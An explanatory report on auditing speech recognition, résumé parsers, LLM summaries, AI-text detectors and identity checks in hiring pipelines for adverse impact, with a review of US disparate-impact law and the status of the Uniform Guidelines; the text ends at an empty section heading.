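# Auditing upstream AI components in hiring pipelines for adverse impact

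## How an error before scoring can change who is hired

Many employers use software to process applications before a person makes the first decision. A *hiring pipeline* is the sequence of tools and people that handle an application before the employer decides. In a recorded video interview, the applicant answers set questions alone on camera. Software transcribes the answers, a statistical model scores the transcript, and a recruiter uses the scores to choose whom to call.

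A *scoring model* turns processed answers or documents into a score or rank. One example is a regression that rates an interview answer from one to five. An *upstream component* is a tool whose output feeds a later tool or person and is not itself the score or the decision. Examples are automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text, and résumé parsers, which pull job titles and dates out of documents. The scoring model receives only their output. If an ASR service gets more words wrong for one group, that group may score lower even though the same formula applies to everyone. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*, Allison Koenecke, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, says that using one speech model for all applicants looks fair at face value, but that a biased model produces different outcomes for different people.

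This research question is fairly new. The Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023), the outline of a reporting project, stated that nobody had studied whether transcription in hiring tools treats speakers equally. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) have since studied it in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*.

### One answer, from recording to shortlist

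A hypothetical employer has 1,000 recorded interviews, 500 with applicants whose first language is English and 500 with other applicants. One applicant, asked about adapting to a sudden change at work, says "I rerouted the orders and retrained two colleagues." The ASR system transcribes this as "I rooted the orders and we trained two colleagues."

HireVue, a US company that sells recorded-interview software, has published enough about its system to show what could happen next. A diagram from HireVue (2022) shows four stages: audio recording, transcribed answer, numerical representation and competency score. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, most of them HireVue staff, gives more detail.

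The audio goes first to Rev AI, a third-party transcription service. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* puts the service's average word error rate in English, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, below 10%. Answers last about a minute and three quarters, so at a conversational 150 words a minute, even a good error rate of 10% would mean about 26 errors per answer. Error rates for different groups can also differ quite a lot from the average.

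The system then converts the transcript into two kinds of numbers. Some are one if a given word occurs and zero if it doesn't. Another 768 come from RoBERTa, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. If the system has an input for "retrained", the transcription error changes it from one to zero, and may change the input for "trained" from zero to one. The error also changes the RoBERTa numbers, because it changes the context.

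The scoring model is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the inputs fitted in a way that keeps the weights small. The effect of a transcription error on the score is therefore

change in score = Σ *w*ⱼ (*x*ⱼ′ − *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ⱼ is the input that a perfect transcript would have produced, *x*ⱼ′ is the input from the actual transcript and *w*ⱼ is the model's weight on it. An error in a word that carries no weight, and that leaves the other inputs alone, costs nothing. A single error in a word that does carry weight will usually cost little. Many errors that push the same way can cost a good deal. The weights come from training on the ratings of human evaluators, who watched the videos. An evaluator would have heard "retrained", whereas the model has only the transcript.

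HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026) gives a template for acting on scores, with three tiers. The recruiter advances applicants in the top tier (67–100%), and views the interviews in the middle tier (36–66%) before advancing, holding or rejecting them. In the low tier (0–33%), the recruiter views interviews only "if volumes are insufficient", and then holds or rejects. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says the company's interviews "don't replace recruiters", which seems a fair description of the middle tier. But if the higher tiers fill the places, nobody may ever listen to an applicant whom transcription errors have pushed into the low tier.

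A transcription error can also affect an applicant in two ways that don't involve a wrong score. First, an unusable transcript produces an "Insufficient Data" result instead of a score, and if one question fails this way, the whole interview does. A HireVue help page lists "very strong accent" among the common causes, along with background noise and low volume. A separate HireVue FAQ acknowledges that its processes "may misunderstand what is said" and presents the missing score as a fail-safe. A missing score is probably better than a wrong one, provided the applicant gets a retake and completes it. Second, errors can influence a recruiter who reads the transcript. According to *Lost in Transcription* (2026), subtitle errors lower people's evaluations of both the speaker and the content.

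### The measures

In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues report real numbers for most of the quantities an audit needs. They recorded 511 college students in mock video interviews, and at least three trained raters judged each student on hireability and six other qualities. The researchers trained a model to predict those ratings from the students' words (transcribed by IBM's speech recognition service), voices, and facial and body movements. They then simulated a shortlist of the top 10%, once from the human ratings and once from the model's scores.

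A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get through. When the model's hireability scores decided who got through, the rate was 11% for women and 8% for men. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For men, it was 0.70 (calculated from the unrounded rates).

The *four-fifths rule* treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as an indication of adverse impact, so 0.70 fails it. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on employee selection issued by the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The Guidelines may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind "decades-old" hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the Guidelines allow for exceptions where numbers are small.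 Here, a tenth of 511 students is about 51 places, and the ratio falls from 1.0 under the human ratings to 0.70 under the model when roughly four of those places pass from men to women.

The *standardized mean difference*, *d*, compares two groups' scores before anyone applies a cutoff. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. Booth and colleagues subtract women's average from men's, so their *d* of −0.37 for the model's hireability scores means that women scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on average.

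*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for its purpose. Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.24 between their automated interview scores and measures of job performance in five organizations. The same system's scores correlate at 0.66 with human ratings of the interviews. The 0.66 correlation shows that the model reproduces the raters' judgments fairly well, not that it predicts job performance.

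### Adverse impact and disparate impact

*Adverse impact* is a statistical finding that one group's selection rate is substantially lower than another's. *Disparate impact* is a legal claim that a neutral practice unlawfully disadvantages a protected group. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but an auditor should not, because the statistic alone does not establish the legal claim.

The claim goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the company openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it made a high school diploma a condition of transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two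 aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same tests, an impact ratio of about 0.10.

The appeals court had found no discriminatory purpose and allowed the requirements. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer's intent is good. The company had to show that each requirement had a manifest relationship to the job. It could not, because it had adopted both without meaningful study, and employees who met neither were performing satisfactorily.

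A shared ASR service is similarly fair in form, since it runs the same software on every recording. But *Griggs* does not make every low ratio unlawful. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can generally answer a finding of adverse impact by validating the procedure. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, so a claimant would still have to connect a low ratio between the two language groups in the invented example to national origin or another ground in the statute.

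### Component error, biased scores and unequal selection

An audit has to distinguish three findings, none of which implies the next. *Unequal component error* means that a tool makes more mistakes for one group, as when an ASR service transcribes more of that group's words incorrectly. *Biased scores* show measurement bias, meaning that they differ between groups in a way that does not reflect a difference in the quality being measured. *Unequal selection* means that the groups advance at different rates.

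Auditors need to measure which groups ASR transcribes less accurately. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that in Fair-speech, a dataset of recordings with speaker demographics, several non-native groups had significantly lower error rates than average, though one would expect ASR to do worse with people who learned English later in life. Native speakers had very slightly higher error rates than average. The large gap was between men and women, with more errors for men.

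Even if an audit finds unequal error, the scores may still be unbiased, because the extra mistakes may affect words with little or no weight, or raise some scores and lower others. An error can help an applicant if the software inserts a word that raises the score. Accurate transcripts do not guarantee unbiased scores either, because a model trained on prejudiced ratings can reproduce the prejudice from a perfect text.

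The link between biased scores and unequal selection is just as weak. Booth and colleagues treat the human ratings as the true scores and measure bias by how far the model's gap between men's and women's scores differs from the raters' gap. Three of their seven qualities are useful to compare.

| Quality | *d*, human ratings | *d*, model scores | Impact ratio, human ratings | Impact ratio, model scores |
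|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | −0.11 | −0.37 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Openness | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Perceived intelligence | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The gap widens by nearly the same amount in every row, between 0.23 and 0.26, but the impact ratio falls sharply for openness, moderately for hireability and not at all for perceived intelligence. Selection at a top-10% cutoff depends on the highest scores in each group, and the average is a poor guide to those, especially with about 51 places. These figures can't be attributed to ASR in particular, because the model also used voices and faces. Booth and colleagues add that the model's predictions covered a narrower range than the ratings, which may have inflated *d*.

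An employer can't tell from selection rates alone whether scores are biased. In the last row, men's and women's human ratings differ by a trivial 0.06, yet the shortlist still fails the four-fifths rule. Groups can also differ in the quality being measured. Booth and colleagues give the example of height: a measure isn't biased just because it shows that men are taller than women on average. Bias is harder to spot when selection rates are equal. If one group gives better answers on average but the ASR service garbles more of them, its scores can fall to the other group's level, and the employer then selects both groups at the same rate.

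### Why final outcomes are not enough

The cheapest audit compares selection rates at the end of the pipeline. It can detect a disparity, which makes it a sensible start for an employer that has never checked for one, but it can't identify the cause. An impact ratio of 0.70 could come from mistranscribed answers, biased training ratings, a cutoff that happens to widen the gap, or recruiters' choices in the middle tier. A new ASR service would fix only the transcription errors.

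A model that no longer changes after training always gives the same inputs the same score, so Booth and colleagues argue that any bias in its outputs must come from upstream. Their argument is a useful reason to look beyond the model, but it doesn't identify which tool is responsible, because they also count the training data and the developers' own decisions as upstream. This report defines upstream components much more narrowly.

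Outcomes can also look fine despite transcription errors. Liff and colleagues trained their scoring model with a penalty on differences between groups by gender, race or ethnicity, and age, and the resulting gaps were small, with *d* between −0.14 and 0.06. Such a penalty could offset transcription errors that fall more heavily on one of those groups. But it would change the model's weights without correcting the transcripts, so the applicants with the worst transcripts could still rank well below where their answers should put them, even if the group averages matched. First language was not among the penalized categories, so any protection for the 500 applicants with other first languages in the invented example would be incidental. A new ASR supplier, a retrained model or a different cutoff can also undo the offset, and an employer that has checked only the final rates will not know it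 was relying on it.

### The order of the audit

1. Map the pipeline and every component in it.
2. Decide which stages to test under US law.
3. Measure each component's errors by group.
4. Rescore the same applicants with those errors corrected, and compare the scores.
5. Turn the score differences into selection rates and impact ratios.
6. Test whether the scores are equally valid across groups.
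7. Look separately for harm to disabled applicants, which group ratios can miss.
8. Find the component responsible, correct it and test again.
9. Settle what the employer, the platform vendor and the component supplier each answer for.

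## Mapping the pipeline and its components

An inventory lists every step of the hiring pipeline in order. To build one, the auditor follows a single application from submission to decision and notes each point where something changes, adds to or stops it. Repeating this with an application that goes wrong, such as a recording with poor sound, is useful because failures often take a different route. Vendor documents are a reasonable starting point, but a few test applications through the employer's own account will show how that employer has set up the system.

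For each component, the inventory should record:

- its input and output
- its supplier, version and settings
- the tool or person that uses the output
- whether it can reject or delay an applicant
- what happens when it fails

Auditors can easily misjudge whether a component can reject or delay an applicant. For example, a transcription service makes no hiring decisions, but an unusable transcript can still stop an application.

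### A commercial interview system

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* and HireVue's readiness guide contain enough to fill in most of the record for the company's AI-scored interviews.

| | Transcription | Language model | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Applicant's audio | Transcript | Numbers from the language model |
| Output | Transcript | 768 numbers per answer | Competency score |
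| Supplier | Rev.ai | HireVue, building on RoBERTa | HireVue |
| Version and settings | Rev.ai version, language | Which of 19 models, one per competency | Model version, minimum content for a score |
| Next user | Language model | Scoring model | Recruiter |
| Can reject or delay? | Yes, if it returns too little text | Not on its own | Yes, through the employer's cutoff |
| On failure | A person reviews the answer | Ask the vendor | HireVue can pause scoring and rescore |

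HireVue's older statement, which carries a 2022 copyright, includes inputs for single words, and a misheard "retrained" would change these directly. The 2025 statement appears to have dropped them, so the same mistake would affect the score only through the numbers that represent the whole answer. An auditor who tested the older system would therefore have to test again.

The procedure for answers that can't be scored has changed too. Under the older template, an applicant with insufficient data does a retake, whereas under the 2025 statement the answer goes to a person. HireVue tracks how often this happens for each customer. An auditor also needs the rate for each demographic group, since a strong accent can be the cause. Recruiters also rate the answers of applicants who decline AI scoring, using the same scale. The final pool can therefore mix machine scores and human ratings, and the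 records should show which is which.

HireVue keeps the scoring model fixed while an employer fills a given set of vacancies, so that everyone competes under the same rules. It also says that it will incorporate Rev.ai's periodic improvements "as they are made", but doesn't say whether it waits until the employer has finished hiring. If it doesn't wait, two applicants for the same job could be scored by the same model but transcribed by different versions of the transcription software. HireVue (2025) promises "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects" in a product overview, but auditors need the software's version number and date for the inventory.

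Suppliers also differ between products. The readiness guide lists ElevenLabs as the transcription supplier for AI Interviewer, a conversational product, and Google Cloud, Zoom or Microsoft Teams for Interview Insights, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarize interviews for recruiters. An employer that uses Interview Insights alongside scored interviews should ask whether the score and the summary come from the same transcript, because a test of one transcription service won't cover another. In the 2025 statement, HireVue called Rev.ai its only supplier of AI components. Both documents may be accurate, because the statement covers scored assessments and the guide covers the whole platform, but an employer that read only the statement would have missed most of the suppliers.

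Finally, employers set the score thresholds, tier labels and pass/fail rules themselves. Two employers can run the same software and have quite different pipelines, so an audit of one employer's pipeline is weak evidence about the other's.

### Résumé parsers, document readers and translation

A résumé parser looks for names, dates, job titles and skills, often by relying on familiar headings and formats. Applicants who learned to write résumés in another country may use other headings, put the family name first or list qualifications that the parser has no entry for. Document readers, which turn scanned certificates into text, have a similar problem with unfamiliar scripts and accented letters. In both cases the likely error is an omission, and the scoring model cannot distinguish a skill the parser missed from one the applicant lacks.

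Parser omissions can be very common. *JobMatchAI* (2026), which describes a research prototype for matching applicants to jobs, reports that 94% of the skills its parser listed from 45 résumés were correct, but that the parser found only 12% of the skills present. These omissions limited the quality of the later matching. The parser extracted education correctly from all 45 résumés, though with a sample that small its true failure rate could still be about 6%. The results are not broken down by group, and a prototype is a poor guide to commercial parsers, so an employer would have to measure its own parser's errors by group.

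There is better evidence that damage of this kind can change a ranking. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. Changing only the name to suggest a different race or gender pushed a top-five résumé out of the top five about 46% of the time. The researchers also tried changes unrelated to race or gender, including adding ten small typos and removing all line breaks, which is roughly what a bad parser does to a page. The rankings were sometimes as sensitive to these changes as to the demographic ones. The study simulated a hiring task with models that are now old, and a top-five cutoff is tight enough for small changes to matter. Still, the results suggest that a parser that damages one group's formatting more often could lower that group's résumés in the ranking, even if it gets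 every word right.

If an employer accepts answers in several languages and translates them into English before scoring, translation errors affect only applicants who answered in other languages. An auditor can measure the effect by having bilingual reviewers correct a sample of the translations and then rescoring them. Until then, the inventory should list the translation component's effect as unmeasured.

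### Language-model summaries

Summarizing involves leaving things out and choosing how to describe what remains. Even when every statement is true, one applicant may come across as a leader and another as merely capable.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested whether changing the name on a résumé changes how language models summarize it. They used 1,073 synthetic résumés and real job postings, gave each résumé eight names suggesting men and women of four racial or ethnic groups, and had four language models write nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did. For one chief executive role, the same applicant was credited with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management,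 organizational development" under another.

The researchers then had two language models play the recruiter and score each applicant's fit from one to ten. If *k* of the eight versions of an applicant reach the cutoff, the share of name pairs with opposite outcomes is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28.

For example, the share is 25% when one version fails and seven pass. With a cutoff of six and summaries from one of the four models, the average share was 3–6% when the simulated recruiters read the résumé, 4% when they read the full summary, and 9–10% when they read only the assessment. An employer could reasonably respond by asking for factual summaries and leaving the assessment to its recruiters.

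The assessments did not consistently disadvantage any group, so an impact ratio could look fine even though individual applicants gained or lost because of their names. Nghiem and colleagues found that rerunning the model with the same name is an easy partial check. Of the assessments that changed a great deal with a new name, 72–88% also changed a great deal on a rerun with the same name. An auditor can therefore find most of the fragile cases without knowing anyone's race or gender.

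Seshadri and colleagues did find differences between groups when they compared summaries on measures such as reading ease and positive tone. Up to 20% of their statistical tests showed a difference by race, compared with 3% by gender. A significant test shows that a difference is probably real but doesn't measure its size. Nghiem and colleagues also found significant average differences that were too small to matter, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Neither study used real recruiters to make the decisions or tested Claude Sonnet, the model in HireVue's product.

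### Detectors of AI-written text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, using a quantity called perplexity. AI-generated text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts how seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders.

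That result dates from 2023, and newer evidence is more mixed. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts, and six flagged more than 88%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so these figures show that many detectors are unusable but not whether they flag non-native speakers more often. Editing by a native speaker cut one detector's false flag rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%.

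Commercial detectors do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) included 192 human-written résumés in their tests. Three commercial tools flagged almost none of them, while an open-source one flagged 69%. This is the most relevant evidence on document type, but the researchers tuned each tool's threshold on the same texts they tested it on, which makes the tools look more accurate than they are. They also did not compare groups of writers. Length may also matter. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words, and many answers on application forms are shorter than that.

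The closest evidence to a test in hiring comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to a US master's program, with free access from its maker. They found that it flagged almost none of the applicants from the three years before ChatGPT, and saw no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants or those who took English tests more often than others.

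Equal false-positive rates don't rule out adverse impact, though. In the 2025 cycle, the detector flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones, presumably because international applicants used AI more. The program did not screen essays with a detector, but if it had rejected everyone with a flagged essay, 30.7% of international and 61.4% of domestic applicants would have remained, an impact ratio of 0.50. Differences in AI use could produce that ratio even if every flag were correct.

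Some of those applicants may only have wanted help with their English. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged 38–80% of the edited versions, depending on the tool and the abstracts' age, but none of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15. The researchers did not test multilingual writers separately. An employer that allows AI help with grammar but rejects flagged applications may be rejecting people who followed its rules.

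People can also act as detectors. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers could often recognize AI-written essays, and they gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written. An inventory should therefore note whether recruiters have instructions about suspected AI use, even if the employer hasn't bought a detection tool.

### Identity checks and background checks

A remote identity check typically compares a selfie with the photograph on an official document. It can wrongly reject someone because the camera captures their skin tone poorly, the software doesn't recognize the document, or the face-matching model is less accurate for their group. In a hiring pipeline, the check may come before anyone has looked at the application.

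*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones. The study concerned access to US government services, but job applicants would go through much the same steps. Four products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth wrongly rejected 53.1%. The product with the 15.8% rate rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than average. Two products showed no difference between groups.

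"No difference" here means that every group's rejection rate fell within a margin around the product's average. For one of the two products, the average was 14.3% and the margin was 7.9 percentage points, so it could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. An employer should look at the actual rejection rates and find out whether a rejected applicant can try again or ask for a person to review the result. Without either option, even the best of the five products would have turned away about one genuine person in ten.

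Background checks that match records by name produce more false matches for people with common names. In an invented example, a database holds one million records. A name shared by one person in 1,000 will match about 1,000 of them by chance, and a name shared by one in 100,000 will match about ten. If a group has relatively few surnames, its members will get more false matches under the same rule. Requiring the date of birth to match as well, with birthdays spread evenly over 40 years, reduces the expected false matches to about 0.07 and 0.0007, though the hundredfold difference remains. A tool that accepts spelling variants of a transliterated name will match more strangers, while a strict one may miss the applicant's own records.

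The auditor should record which identifiers must match, how much variation the tool allows and who reviews a match before the employer sees it. Counting how many matches reviewers or applicants later overturn in each group gives the employer a first measure of its own error rate.

### What to log

An auditor can't repeat a test on material that nobody kept. The following records allow someone to rebuild each applicant's path.

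| Record | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| Raw audio or original file | Making a more accurate version to compare |
| Each component's output | Locating the step where an error entered |
| Confidence values | Choosing passages to check by hand |
| Versions, settings and dates | Rerunning the same system, and spotting changes |
| Score, with any missing score and its cause | Measuring the effect of an error |
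| Decision, and who or what made it | Calculating selection rates |

Confidence values are a component's estimates of how likely its output is to be right, such as a probability for each transcribed word. They help an auditor find likely errors quickly, but they can't replace a human check, because a component may assign high confidence to wrong output more often for one group than for another.

The raw recording is the most valuable item and the easiest to lose. HireVue says it keeps all the raw data it needs to rescore interviews. It recommends keeping the data for two years but follows the employer's policy, so an employer with a short deletion schedule could delete the data before an audit begins. Logs should also cover applicants who dropped out after a failed upload or identity check, because a file of scored applicants would leave them out.

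### Learning who belongs to which group

HireVue depends on employers for the demographic data it uses to monitor live systems. The most direct way for an employer to get this data is to ask applicants for it on a voluntary form that is separate from the application and hidden from recruiters. Answers will be incomplete, and people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to reply, so the auditor should compare the selection rates of applicants who answered and those who didn't.

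Guessing a person's group from their name, face or voice avoids the form but adds another component with its own errors. Nghiem and colleagues treat names as signals of race and gender rather than as facts about a person, which works in an experiment where the signal is the thing under test. In an audit of real applicants, wrong guesses hide real gaps. If two groups are the same size and the tool puts a share *m* of each into the other at random, then

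observed gap = (1 − 2*m*) × true gap.

With one person in ten in the wrong group, a gap in average scores looks only 80% as large as it is.

An employer can also pay volunteers with known backgrounds to record test interviews. This is a good way to measure component errors without using applicants' data, but it can't show who was selected from the real pool.

The privacy risk of using real data comes mostly from joining records together. A voice recording identifies the speaker even without a name, and linking it to their ethnicity, score and rejection creates a file that could do harm if it leaked or a manager looked through it. The identity study offers a workable model. Participants reported their own characteristics, the government agency kept the data in its own storage, the vendors had to delete their copies within 24 hours, and the university analysts received only de-identified records.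 For a hiring audit, the employer could hold group membership in a separate file, linked to the recordings by random codes, and set a date for destroying the link. It should keep the link until the auditor has finished retesting any correction.

### The invented example

In the invented example, an ASR service transcribes 1,000 recordings, 500 by applicants whose first language is English and 500 by other applicants. A scoring model rates each transcript, and the employer advances applicants whose scores reach a cutoff. The pipeline has no résumé parser, summary or identity check, and recruiters don't override the cutoff. This makes it simpler than most real pipelines and lets an auditor trace a transcription error through to the employer's decision.

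We assume that the employer has kept the audio, transcripts, versions, scores and decisions, and that every applicant has reported their first language. First language is a sensible grouping for testing speech recognition, but an imperfect proxy for national origin, the category that US law protects. An applicant from Nigeria or India may have grown up speaking English, while one born in Texas to a Mexican American family may have grown up speaking Spanish. The 500 "others" could also include speakers of dozens of languages, and an ASR service may transcribe some of them more accurately than it transcribes native English speakers. The employer should ask about national origin separately and break down the "others" as far as the sample size allows.

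## Choosing which stage to test under US law

An auditor can calculate selection rates for a whole hiring pipeline or for each stage at which applicants drop out. A tool that only passes its output to a later stage, such as an automatic speech recognition (ASR) service, has no selection rate of its own. This makes it harder to analyze legally, because a disparate impact claim has to be about a particular practice, and an ASR service might be a practice of its own or only part of one.

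### The particular practice

Under Title VII's disparate impact rules, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a claimant must demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" on a ground the statute covers. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative with less impact.

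A claimant who challenges several practices has to show that each one causes a disparity. But if the claimant can show that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may analyze the whole process as one practice. An employer that shows that a specific practice does not cause the disparity doesn't have to justify that practice.

### Is transcription a practice of its own?

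Title VII does not define "employment practice", so both answers are arguable.

The reasons for treating transcription separately are mostly practical. Someone chose the ASR service and could replace it without changing the scoring model. An auditor can substitute accurate transcripts, rescore the same applicants and see what changes, which makes this a clear case of "separation for analysis". Naming the ASR service also lets a claimant propose a more accurate service as the alternative, which is easier to specify than "a fairer interview".

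The argument against testing transcription as its own stage is that nobody passes or fails it. On this view, the employment practice is selecting people by interview score, and the ASR service is like the scanner that reads the answer sheets of a written exam. A faulty scanner may well explain why one group failed the exam, but the exam is still the employment practice.

The choice of stage also affects the employer's defense. If the challenged practice is transcription, it is odd to ask whether it is job related, because transcription doesn't measure anything about an applicant. The employer would argue that machine transcription is cheap and fast, which sounds like a business reason, and the claimant would reply that transcription errors have no relation to any job. If the challenged practice is the interview score, the question is the more familiar one of whether scores based on the transcripts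 the system actually produces relate to job performance.

If the ASR service only feeds the interview score, the score seems the better practice to test, with the ASR service as a possible cause of the disparity in it. But if an unusable transcript can end an application, the ASR service has its own pass and fail rates like any other hurdle, and a court would probably treat it as a practice.

The separability exception probably won't help many claimants. A claimant who can't see inside a vendor's system might argue that its elements are inseparable, but a court could respond that lack of access doesn't make them inseparable and order the vendor to produce the transcripts. The exception would fit better if a single model scored the audio directly, with no transcript to correct. A successful substitution test rules out the exception because the auditor has separated the elements, but a claimant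 with that result no longer needs the exception.

### An acceptable final result: *Connecticut v. Teal*

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defense that a selection process is lawful as long as its final numbers are fair. A Connecticut state agency had provisionally promoted several Black employees to supervisor. They had to pass a written exam to keep the post, and they failed. They sued, arguing that the exam disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was not related to the job.

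Before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. The rates in the table come from the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, and the numbers of passes come from a lawyer's statement at oral argument before the Court. The numbers of promotions were calculated from the rates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
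| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 for Black candidates |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 0.59 for white candidates |

The exam failed the four-fifths rule, but the final result favored Black candidates because the state then promoted about 42% of the Black candidates who had passed and 17% of the white ones. Connecticut argued that the final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defense, and the trial court agreed. The appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court affirmed the reversal, five to four.

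The majority reasoned that Title VII protects the individual employee's opportunity to compete. The 22 Black candidates who failed the exam gained nothing from the promotion of 11 others, and an employer can't justify discriminating against some members of a group by treating other members well. Connecticut could still have won by showing that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs.

An interview score with a cutoff works much like that exam. Under *Teal*, an applicant excluded by the cutoff can still bring a claim even if recruiters later offset the disparity when choosing among those who passed. *Teal* applies less directly to a transcription error that merely lowers a score, because the case concerned what the Court called a "pass-fail barrier". An applicant in the invented example would do better to challenge the cutoff and cite the ASR errors to explain the low ratio there. Transcription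 itself closely resembles Connecticut's exam if an unusable transcript ends the application.

### The bottom line in the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines together in 1978. Under the text published by the EEOC, the employer first checks whether the total selection process for a job has an adverse impact. If it does, the employer should evaluate the individual components. If it doesn't, the agencies will usually not expect the employer to test or validate the components, and will not take action over any one of them.

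The Guidelines list two situations in which the agencies will look at individual components even if the overall selection process shows no adverse impact. The first is when a procedure helps continue a pattern of job assignments caused by past discrimination. The second is when courts or agencies have generally found a procedure, such as a height requirement, not to be job related in similar circumstances. The agencies may also ask for component tests in other "unusual circumstances".

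The agencies presented the bottom-line approach as a matter of their own discretion, so it does not conflict with *Teal*, which came four years later. The approach covered only which cases the agencies would usually bring, and it never prevented a rejected applicant from suing. An employer that tests components only after seeing a poor final result is therefore following the agencies' priorities, but it can still be liable for a component's adverse impact when the final result looks fine.

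The word "component" can also mislead, because in this passage of the Guidelines it means a part of the selection process, such as one section of a multipart test. The passage does not deal with software inside such a part. For a recorded interview, the natural reading is that the employer tests the interview score for adverse impact and then looks inside the interview for the cause.

The records that the Guidelines call for are not enough for an upstream audit. They cover sex and five racial and ethnic groups, of which only "Hispanic" has any link to language, so an employer that kept only these records could not compare the two language groups in the invented example. Keeping no records is worse, because the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data if the employer also has fewer people from a group in the job than expected from the labor market.

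### The Guidelines' current status

The EEOC was still extending this approach in May 2023, when its *Title VII and AI* explained how existing adverse impact requirements could apply to selection tools that use AI.

President Trump reversed the policy in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the EEOC then planned, in an internal memo, to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions, as the EEOC interpreted them, were constitutional. On June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not.

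The EEOC's July agenda includes a final rule to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and a separate proposed rule to rescind their recordkeeping requirements, according to *The Big Ten*, a blog post by the law firm Constangy. Another firm, Ogletree, points out that an agenda lists what an agency intends to do and doesn't change the law. But the EEOC has been working through the list. It rescinded its affirmative action guidelines on July 6, and by October it had sent the rescission of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360. On October 8, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

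By early December 2026, the legal press did not appear to have reported a final rule on the Uniform Guidelines. An auditor should check the Federal Register for one before describing the Guidelines as in force or rescinded. The Labor Department's own copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June. A rescission by the EEOC alone would presumably leave that copy in place.

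### The June 2026 opinion

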